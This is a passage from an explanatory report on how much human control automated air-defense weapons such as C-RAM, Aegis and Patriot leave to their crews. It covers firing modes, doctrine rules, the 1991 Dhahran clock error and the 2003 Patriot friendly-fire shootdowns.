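The surroundings were harder, though, because a base in Iraq had friendly helicopters and transport aircraft flying in and out at low altitude, often close to the line between the gun and an incoming round. Even if the computer selected the right target, the gun could hit a helicopter that crossed its line of fire. C-RAM therefore depends on airspace control, which means knowing where friendly aircraft are and blocking the gun from firing in unsafe directions.

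At sea, Phalanx fires solid metal rounds, and those that miss usually fall into the water. Around an Iraqi base, they could have fallen on a town, so C-RAM fires explosive shells that destroy themselves in the air if they hit nothing. Fragments still fall, but they are much less dangerous than dozens of intact rounds for every second of firing.

In C-RAM, the Army also connected the gun, which is self-contained on ships, to separate radars that detect incoming rounds and calculate where they came from. The network warns people to take cover and passes the launch point to forces that can strike back. According to NavWeaps' 2007 account, these forces included a Hunter drone armed with guided bombs. The drone was remotely piloted, so even in this highly automated defense, attacking people on the ground remained a separate job with a human crew.

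NavWeaps says that the first guns reportedly shot down incoming mortar rounds but gives no total. Calculating a success rate would require both that total and the number of rounds the guns fired at and missed. The total would also leave out the benefit of the warnings, which can save lives even when the gun does not fire.

The system remains in service, and the Army now calls it the Land-Based Phalanx Weapon System. In August 2025, the *Video Gallery* of CENTCOM, the American military command for the Middle East, showed an Army air defense brigade firing the gun in an exercise.

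### Does a person approve each C-RAM shot?

Popular accounts disagree on whether a soldier has to approve the engagement or can only veto it. NavWeaps describes the C-RAM system itself as authorizing the gun to open fire, but that page is a naval reference, not Army doctrine.

The Army's general air defense rules fit both versions, because under them a commander could require approval for every burst or permit automatic fire at mortar rounds for a set period. Practice may also have differed between bases and over time. C-RAM can fire automatically, but the public evidence does not establish that its crews routinely let it do so.

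The answer matters less than it would for a slower weapon because there is so little time to decide. In the earlier example, a person had about 10 seconds for a mortar round from 4 km away and about one second for one from 2 km away. In 10 seconds, a soldier can check whether a helicopter is near the line of fire, but has hardly any independent way to confirm that the object on the screen is a mortar round. Approval is therefore useful mainly as a check on the airspace, where the computer's judgment of the target helps least.

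ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before a weapon autonomously uses lethal force, because a person with less time tends to approve the weapon's choice without judging it. ARI would exempt time-critical defensive systems, since the rule would otherwise stop C-RAM from engaging a mortar round from 2 km away. The exemption would leave human approval optional for the kind of weapon that has had automatic modes longest, although these weapons also have an unusually narrow range of targets.

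### One gun, several kinds of authority

The U.S. military has given versions of this gun different permissions depending on what else might be in the line of fire, although the gun and its method of aiming stayed largely the same. At sea, it may fire automatically at missiles and fast aircraft, but an operator must approve shots at boats and helicopters. On land, it may fire only at incoming projectiles, with special ammunition and much closer attention to friendly aircraft.

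Work gives a similar explanation for CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine from 1979 that released a torpedo when it detected a submarine. Once in place, it needed no human supervision. Its designers could accept this because it did not attack surface ships, no civilian vessels operated at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. CAPTOR had much more independence than C-RAM because there was much less nearby that it could hit by mistake.

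This makes Phalanx a poor precedent for arguing that long service justifies giving a weapon wider authority. Its decades at sea are little evidence of how safely the same motion tests would work over a busy airport, or for newer guns that must distinguish slow drones from birds and friendly aircraft. The Army did not treat the ship version's record as sufficient when it brought the gun ashore, and first narrowed the list of targets and changed the ammunition.

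## Aegis: firing rules written in advance and the auto-special setting

An Aegis crew can write its own rules for when the computer fires, which the Navy calls doctrine statements. The captain can have one rule for fast, low objects approaching from a hostile coast and another for high-flying aircraft, and can switch each on or off separately. A Phalanx crew picks a mode and sets a few limits, but the tests for when to fire are built into the gun.

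Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) gives the fullest public account of how crews use them. Scharre, a former Pentagon official, visited the Navy's Aegis training center in Dahlgren, Virginia, where he interviewed its commander, Captain Pete Galluch, and watched a crew fire simulated missiles.

### From radar echo to missile

The SPY radar has flat antennas, fixed to the ship, that together cover every direction. It steers its beams electronically instead of rotating, so it can search, follow more than 100 objects and help guide missiles at the same time, according to the U.S. Navy.

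According to Watermolen, the command and decision computer merges the radar's data with reports from other sensors into a single set of tracks. It also compares each track with the doctrine statements that are switched on. If the ship is going to fire, the weapons control system calculates when to launch and where the missile should meet its target.

That calculation has to allow for delay. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, who ran the Aegis missile defense program, pointed out in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue* that by the time a target appears on the screen, it has moved. A missile flying at 900 m/s covers 90 m in a tenth of a second.

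The computer also has to share out the ship's illuminators, the radars that point at a target near the end of an interceptor's flight. Many of the ship's missiles need one because they home on radar energy reflected from the target. Cruisers have four illuminators and destroyers three, according to The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System*. A destroyer facing ten missiles therefore has to schedule its shots so that an illuminator is free when each interceptor needs one. Newer interceptors with their own radar ease this problem.

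### What a doctrine statement contains

A doctrine statement is an if-then rule. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, a Naval War College paper by a Navy commander, lists the conditions it can contain, drawing on a 1987 engineering article:

- position: range, bearing, altitude or map coordinates
- motion: course, speed, whether the track is inbound, and how close to the ship it will pass
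- identity, meaning the label that the crew or computer has given the track
- the response to an IFF challenge
- category: air, surface or underwater

No item on this list refers only to missiles. The air category includes both missiles and aircraft, so a crew that wants a rule for sea-skimming missiles has to define them by how they fly.

The "then" part can order actions other than firing. According to *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training text, operators use doctrine statements to control the radar, the command and decision computer and the weapons control system. A statement might concentrate the radar on a certain sector, label tracks that behave in a certain way, or prepare or launch a missile.

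### Four levels of control

Scharre describes four settings for using weapons, which he learned about from Galluch. At every setting, someone must also have turned a physical key before a missile can leave the ship.

| Setting | What the computer does | What the crew must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays the track and carries out the crew's commands | Choose the target, work out the shot step by step, and fire |
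| Semi-auto | Works out part of the shot for tracks that match a statement | Complete the preparation, decide, and fire |
| Auto SM | Does more of the preparation | Decide, and take an action to fire |
| Auto-special | Selects matching tracks and fires | Nothing further, though the crew can stop the engagement |

Despite its name, auto SM is a semi-automatic mode, because nothing happens until a person acts. Only auto-special is an automatic mode.

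Other people divide the levels differently. Montgomery mainly distinguishes between operation with and without human approval. Rich Calabrese of Lockheed Martin, which develops Aegis, spoke to The War Zone of operators being "in the loop", but then described "command by negation", in which the computer acts unless they object. Most writers would call that "on the loop". A statement that Aegis keeps a human in the loop can therefore mean either that a person approves each shot or only that a person could veto it.

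A ship can also use several levels at once. The captain might allow auto-special against cruise missiles while requiring approval for every shot at an aircraft.

In the simulator, Scharre timed a manual shot at well under a minute from start to launch. Semi-auto took less than half as long, and in auto-special the missiles launched a few seconds after the crew turned the key. A manual shot might be quick enough against one subsonic missile that appears 25 km away, but probably not against a supersonic missile or a large raid.

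### One invented rule and three tracks

The doctrine statement below is invented, and much simpler than a real one would be:

*If an air track is between bearings 30° and 120°, less than 20 km away, below 300 m and faster than 240 m/s, and will pass within 1 km of the ship, and if it has no "friend" label and has sent no valid IFF reply, engage it in auto-special.*

Suppose three objects come within 20 km of the ship at different times. One is a sea-skimming missile. The other two are friendly jets flying home low and fast, one with working IFF and one with failed IFF.

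| Condition | Missile | Jet with working IFF | Jet with failed IFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing 30° to 120° | 75° | 80° | 80° |
| Below 300 m | 5 m | 150 m | 150 m |
| Faster than 240 m/s | 300 m/s | 260 m/s | 260 m/s |
| Will pass within 1 km | 0.1 km | 0.5 km | 0.5 km |
| No "friend" label | No label | Labeled friend | No label |
| No valid IFF reply | No reply | Valid reply | No reply |
| Result | Ship fires | Ship holds fire | Ship fires |

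The computer fires at the second jet because the jet meets the same criteria as the missile. The jet's radio equipment is faulty, but Aegis is working correctly. It is applying a rule the crew wrote, under which silence is sufficient evidence of a threat.

The crew would have only seconds to notice a mistake before the launch, but they could still destroy their missile in flight, as Galluch had the crew do in Scharre's demonstration. If the interceptor averages 600 m/s and the jet flies toward it at 260 m/s, they close the 20 km in about 23 seconds, which is enough time to press a button if somebody already suspects a mistake.

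The crew could also tighten the rule to exclude the jet. Lowering the ceiling from 300 m to 50 m would do this, but the rule would then miss any missile flying between those heights. Raising the minimum speed to 280 m/s would also work, but the rule would then miss slower missiles. The crew could instead tell pilots to return only on bearings outside the sector, but this would fail if a damaged aircraft took the shortest way home through the sector.

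Changing the action from auto-special to semi-auto would leave the rule's conditions unchanged. The computer would then prepare a shot at the jet, and an officer could radio the pilot or check the flight schedule before deciding whether to fire. This is the safest change for the jet, but it would slow the response to every real missile that fits the rule.

Roe's *An Operational Computer Program to Control Self Defense Surface Missile System Operations* describes 1991 software for a different shipboard missile system. Operators could set different rules for different sectors around the ship, and could order the system to hold fire or break off an engagement. As a further safeguard, the computer canceled a weapon assignment if the track's label later changed to "friend". A feature like this would protect the second jet only if something corrected its label in time.

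### Who writes and activates the rules

Work on the rules begins months before a ship deploys. A doctrine review board, made up of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work with Aegis, considers the ship's missions, the region and intelligence about likely threats. It then recommends a set of statements to the captain, who approves them. A destroyer going to the Persian Gulf may carry different statements from one going to the western Pacific, because Iranian and Chinese missiles fly differently. Montgomery says crews should update the statements whenever the ship moves to another area.

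Enlisted sailors do much of the detailed work. Under the U.S. Navy's *Fire Controlman (Aegis) (FCA)* (2025), an official list of job tasks, first class petty officers develop, enter and activate doctrine statements, and chief petty officers validate them. Second class petty officers check that the system's settings match the captain's battle orders.

According to Scharre, a sailor may activate a weapons doctrine statement only on the captain's order. The captain may delegate this authority to the tactical action officer on watch, but only in writing.

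Crews group their statements into packages. "Non-saturation" packages are for times when the crew can examine each possible threat, and "saturation" packages are for raids that would overwhelm it. Galluch planned to be able to activate a whole saturation package with one button. He thought that manual control worked well against one or two missiles, but that a watch of ten or twelve people could miss something if they were also fighting small boats, controlling fighters and launching a helicopter.

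Crews usually leave all of this off. Galluch was comfortable sailing for months with no weapons doctrine active, as long as it was tested and ready, because activating it takes seconds. So the captain has to recognize in time that a raid is coming, which USS Stark's crew failed to do in 1987.

### Testing and the physical key

When a ship arrives in its operating area, the crew activates the doctrine statements with the weapons disabled and watches whether ordinary traffic would trigger any of them. This is a sensible test, but it covers only the aircraft nearby at the time. It would not catch the problem with the second jet unless a friendly jet with broken IFF flew past at the right height and speed.

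The crew disables the weapons with the Fire Inhibit Switch. When the key is inserted, a red light shows and the weapons have no firing voltage. Turning the key to the right changes the light to green and makes the weapons live. While the light is red or the key is removed, no software error can launch a missile, because the switch breaks the electrical circuit.

Operating procedures add another barrier to firing. FAS's *Battle Group Operations*, an undated Navy training slide, describes numbered "weapon postures" and warns that no weapon can fire from postures 1, 2 or 3, so an operator must first move the system to a more warlike setting.

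The key also affects how auto-special works in practice. In Scharre's demonstration, the crew activated auto-special with the key on red. When a simulated threat appeared, Galluch ordered the key turned to green. The computer fired, and the tactical action officer immediately turned the key back to red. Scharre took this as a sign of how little the crew trusted the automation.

It also means that a person approved that shot. The crew had seen the track before turning the key, so turning it worked much like pressing a fire button. In a raid, the officer would presumably leave the key on green while the computer fired at one track after another, including some that appeared after the key was turned. The crew would be relying on standing engagement authority only in that situation, which the demonstration did not test.

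Montgomery goes further and says that the Navy does not operate Aegis without a human in the process. By that account, the statements usually require approval, and the key adds a second safeguard. This fits Galluch's description of ordinary practice, but it doesn't rule out using auto-special in an emergency, which is why Galluch kept that setting ready.

### Scharre's case for careful delegation

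Scharre argues that when an Aegis captain activates auto-special, the decision to fire is still the captain's. The captain made it earlier, by approving a rule for a particular place and threat, and the computer carries out that rule. Galluch said the goal was always "a conscious decision to fire a weapon".

Scharre contrasts this with Patriot in 2003, whose crews chose among a few modes that designers had defined years earlier. He also stresses experience. Galluch had served for 18 years, including on three other Aegis ships, before taking command of the destroyer USS Ramage.

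Some theorists hold that serious accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. Scharre's main counterexample is the Navy's submarine safety program, which repeatedly inspects every part that a submarine needs to stay safe. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It then started the program, and by 2003 it had lost no submarine certified under it. Scharre thinks the Aegis community has a similar culture, in which people expect accidents and work constantly to prevent them.

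The argument is convincing about responsibility, because a captain who approved a rule and ordered it activated cannot blame the manufacturer for what the rule contains. But the friendly jet with failed IFF was also shot down under a human plan, so a doctrine statement that a captain approved can produce a result that no captain would have intended.

### Do crews know their own rules?

Scharre's case depends on crews understanding the rules they write, but operators told Montgomery that they did not understand how doctrine statements interact. This was one reason they did not trust Aegis enough to let it fire without approval. They also worried about the radar, which can show false objects or miss real ones in turbulent air or near a cluttered coast.

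Interactions between statements are hard to check because the number of pairs grows quickly. Ten active statements form 45 pairs, and 20 form 190. One statement might label a track hostile because of its speed, and another might make the system fire at any hostile track within 20 km. Each could look reasonable to its reviewer, but together they would make the system fire at something neither author had in mind.

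Galluch said that his crews tested how their statements overlap, so the two accounts partly conflict. Neither rests on much evidence. Scharre relied heavily on the head of the training center and a demonstration there, and Montgomery cites an interview with one former air defense instructor as evidence of the operators' lack of trust. Practice may also vary from ship to ship.

They also draw opposite lessons from the same distrust. Scharre thinks it keeps crews alert. Montgomery sees it as a growing danger, because supersonic missiles may leave too little time for human approval, and opens the paper with an imagined destroyer that is hit while its key is off. Both could be right, since caution does little harm when an aircraft is ten minutes away but may lose the ship when a missile is 20 seconds away.

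Training is another weak point. Filipoff warns in *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4* that scripted training can hide a decline in technical skill and that frequent software updates force crews to relearn their systems. A crew that performs well in a simulator against a single expected track, as the one Scharre describes did, has not shown that it can write good rules for a confused battle.

The ships differ too. Druggan said the Navy had once maintained about 13 versions of the Aegis software and had cut these to three in service by 2021. The older versions had received few improvements while the Navy put new capabilities into new ships. Even ships with the same version can differ slightly in hardware. Watermolen reports that the Navy tells crews about known software defects so they can work around them. This gives crews more to keep in mind when writing rules.

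Large raids are the main reason for having auto-special and also the hardest case to test. The Navy cannot fire dozens of real missiles at a crewed destroyer, so it needs good simulations. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, said in its fiscal year 2018 report that the Navy still had to provide an accredited simulation of the combat system before anyone could adequately assess the system. The Navy was running operational tests of newer versions of the system in fiscal year 2024, according to DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program*.

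Crews may also come to know less about the information their rules use. Druggan said that ships with newer software can fire at missiles beyond their own radar horizon, using data from other ships or aircraft. This gives them more time but adds delay and position errors that the crew cannot check directly. Watermolen reports that machine learning now helps filter the radar's data. The captain may still set a rule such as "within 20 km and inbound", but software that nobody aboard wrote helps determine which radar echoes become tracks.

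Calabrese expects crews to rely more on automation because engagements are getting faster. Lockheed Martin sells that automation and so has a commercial interest in the forecast, but supersonic missiles do leave crews less time to respond. Calabrese also said that newer software can show operators the reasons or probabilities behind its choices. This would help an officer who has 30 seconds to read them but would be of little use in auto-special.

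### The missing combat record

American Aegis ships have fought often since late 2023, but the public record reveals very little about auto-special. In the closest call of the Red Sea campaign, USS Gravely destroyed a Houthi missile with its Phalanx gun (Ziezulewicz 2024, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*). That engagement is not evidence about auto-special, because auto-special fires the ship's missiles.

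The 2026 war with Iran involved heavier fighting. *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026) reports that the destroyer USS Spruance shot down 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during its deployment. USS Frank E. Petersen Jr., another destroyer in the same carrier group, fended off scores of missiles and drones, according to *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home* (Hlad, 2026).

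These totals don't show whether a sailor approved each shot, or whether auto-special would have been useful, which depends on how many weapons arrived together. Four cruise missiles in the same minute might exceed what Galluch thought a crew could handle manually, while four on different days would not.

The safety record is also hard to interpret. In 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Scharre wrote in 2018 that nothing like it had happened in the nearly 30 years since, but in December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter. People made the decision to fire in both cases, so neither is evidence against auto-special.

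No mistaken shootdown under auto-special appears to be publicly known. This is more reassuring the more often crews have used the setting in situations where it could have made a mistake, but the Navy has not published that number. If they have used it in such situations a thousand times without error, the true error rate is probably below 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, but it could be as high as 26 percent if they have used it only ten times.

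## How Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes work

While an Aegis captain can write a separate firing rule for each kind of threat, a Patriot crew mostly chooses between two modes and relies on software to classify and label tracks. A track's label largely determines who may fire at it and how quickly.

### The battery and its chain of command

A Patriot battery has one radar, one control station and up to eight launchers. Like the Aegis radar, the Patriot radar steers its beam electronically, but its antenna faces only the direction from which commanders expect an attack. The same radar searches, tracks, sends IFF challenges and guides missiles in flight. The control station, a shelter mounted on a truck, is the only part of the battery with people in it during a battle.

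According to the U.S. Army's 1987 manual, one of the two operators there starts and monitors engagements while the other keeps the battery from firing at friendly aircraft. A battalion usually has six batteries. Its own control center combines their tracks, settles conflicting identifications and can order a battery to fire.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army's Patriot units work under the operational control of the Air Force and normally need its permission to fire. Until partway through the 2003 Iraq war, a battery could fire without that permission in self-defense or at ballistic missiles, which often arrive too fast for anyone to ask the Air Force first.

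### What the object is, and whose

Patriot classifies a track mainly by how the object flies, though the exact tests are secret. Its designers expected aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 mph (670 m/s), whereas an Iraqi Scud, a tactical ballistic missile, flew at about 3,750 mph (1,680 m/s). *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress, gives both figures.

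| Class | Typical flight | Who could permit fire early in the 2003 war |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Slower, and able to turn, climb or level off | Normally the Air Force |
| Anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar emissions | Fast and straight toward the radar | The battery, in self-defense |
| Tactical ballistic missile | Very fast and steep, along an arc | The battalion and its batteries, with automatic fire available |

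Missiles carry no IFF equipment, so they never reply to a challenge. A friendly jet whose equipment has failed doesn't reply either, and if it is descending fast toward the battery, its flight can resemble that of a missile attacking the radar. If Patriot misclassifies the jet as a missile, the crew no longer needs the Air Force's permission to fire.

The software also has to identify whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile. In the 1987 version, an aircraft gained points for friendly behavior, such as staying in a safe corridor, and lost points for signs of hostility, such as entering a prohibited area or jamming the radar. The software recalculated the total every few seconds. Commanders could choose among three sets of point values, for peacetime, heightened alert and war.

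The real values are secret, so this example uses invented ones. A track gains 3 points for using the safe corridor, loses 3 for coming from enemy territory and loses 3 for entering a prohibited area. At −5 or below, it is classified as "hostile". A friendly jet returning from a raid through the corridor scores 0. If damage forces it to take a shorter route through a prohibited area instead, it scores −6 and is classified as hostile. A valid reply to the encrypted IFF challenge would override the score and make the jet a "true friend", even if an operator had already marked it hostile, but a jet with broken IFF can't send that reply.

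### From label to launch

The crew's "weapons control status", which higher commanders direct, determines which labels expose an aircraft to automatic fire.

| Status | Friend | Unknown | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | No | No | No, though the crew can fire manually |
| Tight | No | No | Yes |
| Free | No | Yes | Yes |

The system stays in "tight" unless someone selects another status, and the crew can set a different status for particular areas. Under "free", an aircraft qualifies as a target if the software has not labeled it friendly, even without positive evidence that it is hostile.

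The computer then works out whether each eligible track threatens a place the battery is defending, and how long the battery can wait before firing. If an aircraft is 70 seconds from an airfield and the interceptor needs 30 seconds to reach the aircraft, the battery has 40 seconds left to fire. The computer ranks the threats and updates the list every second.

Both modes use this list. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to order each engagement, normally starting from the top. In automatic mode, the computer works through the list itself. The crew can have it display each target for up to 30 seconds before firing, which gives them time to object, or they can set this delay to zero. A 30-second delay would be too long for the ballistic missile in the earlier example, which left 14 seconds for a decision.

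Just before launch, the system sends a last IFF challenge. A valid encrypted reply cancels the shot, and a reply in one of the older codes puts it on hold. But if the battery's own IFF equipment is unavailable, the software skips this check and fires. After launch, the crew can still destroy the interceptor in flight. One way is to switch off the radar's transmissions, although the system then loses every track.

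These details date from 1987, and the Army has changed the software many times since, including six times during the 1991 Gulf War alone.

### Why "ready" can mean "fire"

A launcher must be moved from standby to ready before it can fire. In semi-automatic mode, someone still has to order the shot. In automatic mode, if a target has already passed every test and the computer lacks only an available launcher, moving one to ready makes the system fire.

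After Patriot shot down a British jet in 2003, commanders kept launchers in standby so that people could take a second look while the system stayed in automatic mode. Then a battalion officer who wanted only to prepare for a possible missile ordered the launchers from standby to ready, and a battery fired and destroyed an American jet.

The launcher state works much like the Aegis firing key. The Aegis commander in Scharre's demonstration turned the key intending to fire, but the Patriot officer in 2003 gave an order that sounds like preparation and, according to Hawley, either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

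### A mode built for nuclear war

Hawley once asked an engineer at Patriot's main contractor where the logic of the automatic mode came from. The engineer said it was adapted from Safeguard, the 1970s defense against nuclear missiles. Once someone authorized Safeguard to start, its computers controlled most of the battle.

That was reasonable for a system meant to stop a nuclear salvo at the edge of space. No airliners or friendly jets fly there, and a single missed warhead could destroy a city, so a high risk of firing at the wrong object was acceptable. Patriot fires into much lower airspace, where friendly aircraft also fly and tracks are harder to tell apart.

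Hawley worked on studies of Patriot before the Army fielded it in 1984. That early work suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and Hawley recalls that the first guidance to crews was not to use it. Patriot had the mode anyway because the logic was available and might be useful against a massive Cold War attack.

The Army's manual complicates this account. By February 1987 it called automatic the "preferred engagement mode", because the Army expected future wars to be intense. This preference must have concerned aircraft and cruise missiles, since the first Patriot version able to engage ballistic missiles entered service only in July 1988, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. Either the guidance changed within about three years, or it was never as firm as Hawley remembers. Hawley does say that some people in the Army favored automatic operation from the start.

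Hawley makes two criticisms of the mode. The first is that its logic is "brittle", meaning it is unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations, such as that of the damaged jet in the scoring example. A person might know that a raid is returning and that one pilot has reported damage, but the software can use only the criteria that someone entered beforehand.

The second criticism is that automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, because once it is on, the crew has few ways to influence how the computer chooses and engages targets. The 1987 manual does list several controls, including the weapons control status, the delay before firing and orders to hold fire on a particular track. But the crew sets most of these in advance or uses them to stop a shot. The manual describes no way to have the computer fire at clear cases and refer doubtful ones to the crew, beyond the coarse distinction between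 "hostile" and "unknown". The criticism therefore somewhat understates the controls available, but it is fair about how little a crew can do with them in the last seconds.

### The Gulf War makes automatic fire normal

Patriot first fought in 1991, when Iraq fired Scuds at Saudi Arabia and Israel. Hawley argues that semi-automatic operation could not cope with ballistic missiles because the process was too complex and fast for a person to take part in each step. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation at MIT, roughly estimates that a crew needs 10 to 60 seconds to verify a target. Only the low end of that range fits within the 14 seconds of the earlier example.

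Crews therefore switched to automatic, and the mode became the Army's usual way of defending against ballistic missiles. Hawley mentions several reports of close calls during the war, in which the automatic mode nearly led crews to hit friendly forces because of errors in classification or identification. Bertuccelli refers to "ghosting" in the same war, when nonexistent objects appeared on crews' displays. These accounts show that people had noticed the problem 12 years before it killed anyone. The reports of close calls are anecdotal, though, and neither source gives a count, so we can't tell from them how often the software was wrong.

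The Army nevertheless came out of the war with great confidence in the system. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes a culture in which crews were told to react quickly and trust the system "without question". (MANPRINT is the Army's program for designing equipment around the people who use it.) Much of that trust rested on Patriot's apparent success against Scuds, which was later disputed. CSIS notes that Patriot's warhead sometimes failed to destroy the incoming missile completely, and that later studies of the system's performance were inconclusive.

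### The clock error at Dhahran

Patriot's deadliest failure in 1991 was its failure to engage a Scud that hit an Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on February 25 and killed 28 Americans. Alpha Battery, which was protecting the nearby air base, did not fire because its computer had been searching for the missile in the wrong part of the sky.

After Patriot's radar first detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile should be a moment later. It then processes only the echoes from a limited zone, called the range gate, around that point. If the object appears there, the computer confirms it as a Scud and keeps tracking it. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer discards the Scud's echo.

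The prediction depended on the time, which the computer's clock counted in whole tenths of a second. To convert the count to seconds, the software had to multiply it by 0.1. That number has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer could store only 24 bits of it. The GAO figures imply that each tenth of a second came out too short by about 0.0000000954 seconds. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3,600,000 tenths of a second, so the total error was

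3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

A fast missile travels a long way in a third of a second. GAO calculated these shifts in the range gate:

| Hours running | Clock error | Shift in the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

The last row implies a missile speed of about 2,000 m/s. At the 1,680 m/s that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift would be about 575 m. Either shift is far too large for Patriot to track a Scud. Israeli data showed that the gate had moved by 20 percent after eight hours. Patriot could no longer track a Scud once the gate had moved by 50 percent, which would happen after about 20 hours, and Alpha Battery had run for five times that long.

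The Army had that Israeli data on February 11, two weeks before the attack. It released corrected software on February 16, and on February 21 it warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but it did not say how long was too long. Officials assumed that nobody ran the system that long, because the designers had expected Patriot to move often and operate for only a few hours in one place. Rebooting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds.

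GAO found that the corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), drawing on Army documents, reported that it had arrived in Saudi Arabia on February 24 but that nobody installed it in Alpha Battery's computer until after the attack. Both accounts can be right if the tape was in transit within the country between those dates.

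This failure would have happened whether a person had to approve the shot or the system fired automatically, because the computer had lost the target before there was a shot to take.

### From Scuds to a crowded sky

After the Gulf War, the Army prepared Patriot for a wider range of enemies. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) assigned it to defend against "all types of airborne threats", including drones, helicopters, cruise missiles and aircraft, and called ballistic missiles perhaps the most alarming. Crews therefore had to be ready for targets that look much like friendly aircraft while relying on a mode whose logic came from a system that only had to recognize nuclear warheads.

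Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Hawley reports that the Army neither fully corrected the problem in later software nor accounted for it in crews' training and procedures. The computer gained broad authority over aircraft gradually, rather than through any single decision, as the Army added automation to deal with faster and more varied threats.

By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews were using automatic fire against ballistic missiles in airspace full of coalition aircraft. Automatic fire was still formally limited to ballistic missiles, but the software determined which tracks counted as ballistic missiles, so the system could also fire automatically at any aircraft it mistook for one.

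## The three Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen, and an American fighter attacked a Patriot radar. The Patriot batteries had no orders to defend against aircraft. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also fire in self-defense at anti-radiation missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. Both shootdowns therefore began when the system misidentified an aircraft as a missile.

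### The Tornado

The first jet was Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710, the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. A Patriot missile hit it at 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23 (still March 22 in London), at about 5,500 m, just after the pilot had begun to descend. Both crew members died.

The fullest public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the RAF's board of inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules of engagement allowed.

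The computer used that label because its criteria were very broad, covering the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and a jet starting its descent toward the base fit them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq.

IFF failed on both the Patriot battery and the Tornado. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and a simpler unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery could send Mode 4 challenges, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The Tornado had passed a Mode 4 check on the ground, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault the crew did not know about, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. It rejected the idea that the navigator had switched the equipment off.

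A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot. It is less clear whether Mode 1 codes would have. The board counted the lack of Mode 1 codes as a contributing factor, but if a power failure disabled all of the Tornado's IFF equipment, the jet could not have answered a Mode 1 challenge either.

The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States. The crew could therefore reach their battalion only by radio through a neighboring battery, and they had no wider picture of the air traffic. The board thought a crew with that picture would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with broken IFF. It also suspected that the poor link helped explain the missing Mode 1 codes.

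The Tornado's crew had followed the published speeds and heights for returning to base. The board thought the jet might have taken a different route if the planners had allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries and the range of their missiles. Aircraft with failed IFF had a procedure to follow, but a crew could use it only if they knew about the failure.

The board also found that if the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have relabeled the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to fire early. A minute is much longer than the few seconds that justify automatic fire against some missiles, so the crew had time for some checking. However, they believed the missile was heading toward them, and waiting to see whether it turned away would have felt like risking their lives.

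The Ministry of Defence does not name the firing mode, but it states that the crew launched the missile. Scharre adds that a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision. These accounts suggest semi-automatic mode, or at least that a person ordered the shot. The Tornado case is therefore better evidence of how little human approval can add than of a machine firing by itself. People may cite it as the latter because the Defense Science Board called Patriot's general operating protocol in the war "largely automatic".

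### The F-16

On March 24, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile and damaged the radar, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Nobody was hurt. An unnamed defense official quoted in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) explained that the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery.

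Patriot did not fire in this incident, and it is uncertain how close it came. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reported that the battery had locked on to prepare a shot. But Patriot's radar also tracks objects the battery does not plan to shoot, so tracking alone does not prove that a launch was coming.

StrategyPage, a military news site, reported in *Air Defense* (2003) that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. This is the only public claim about the mode, and no official account appears to confirm it. If it is true, this incident was in one way the most dangerous of the three, because nobody was at the console to stop a shot.

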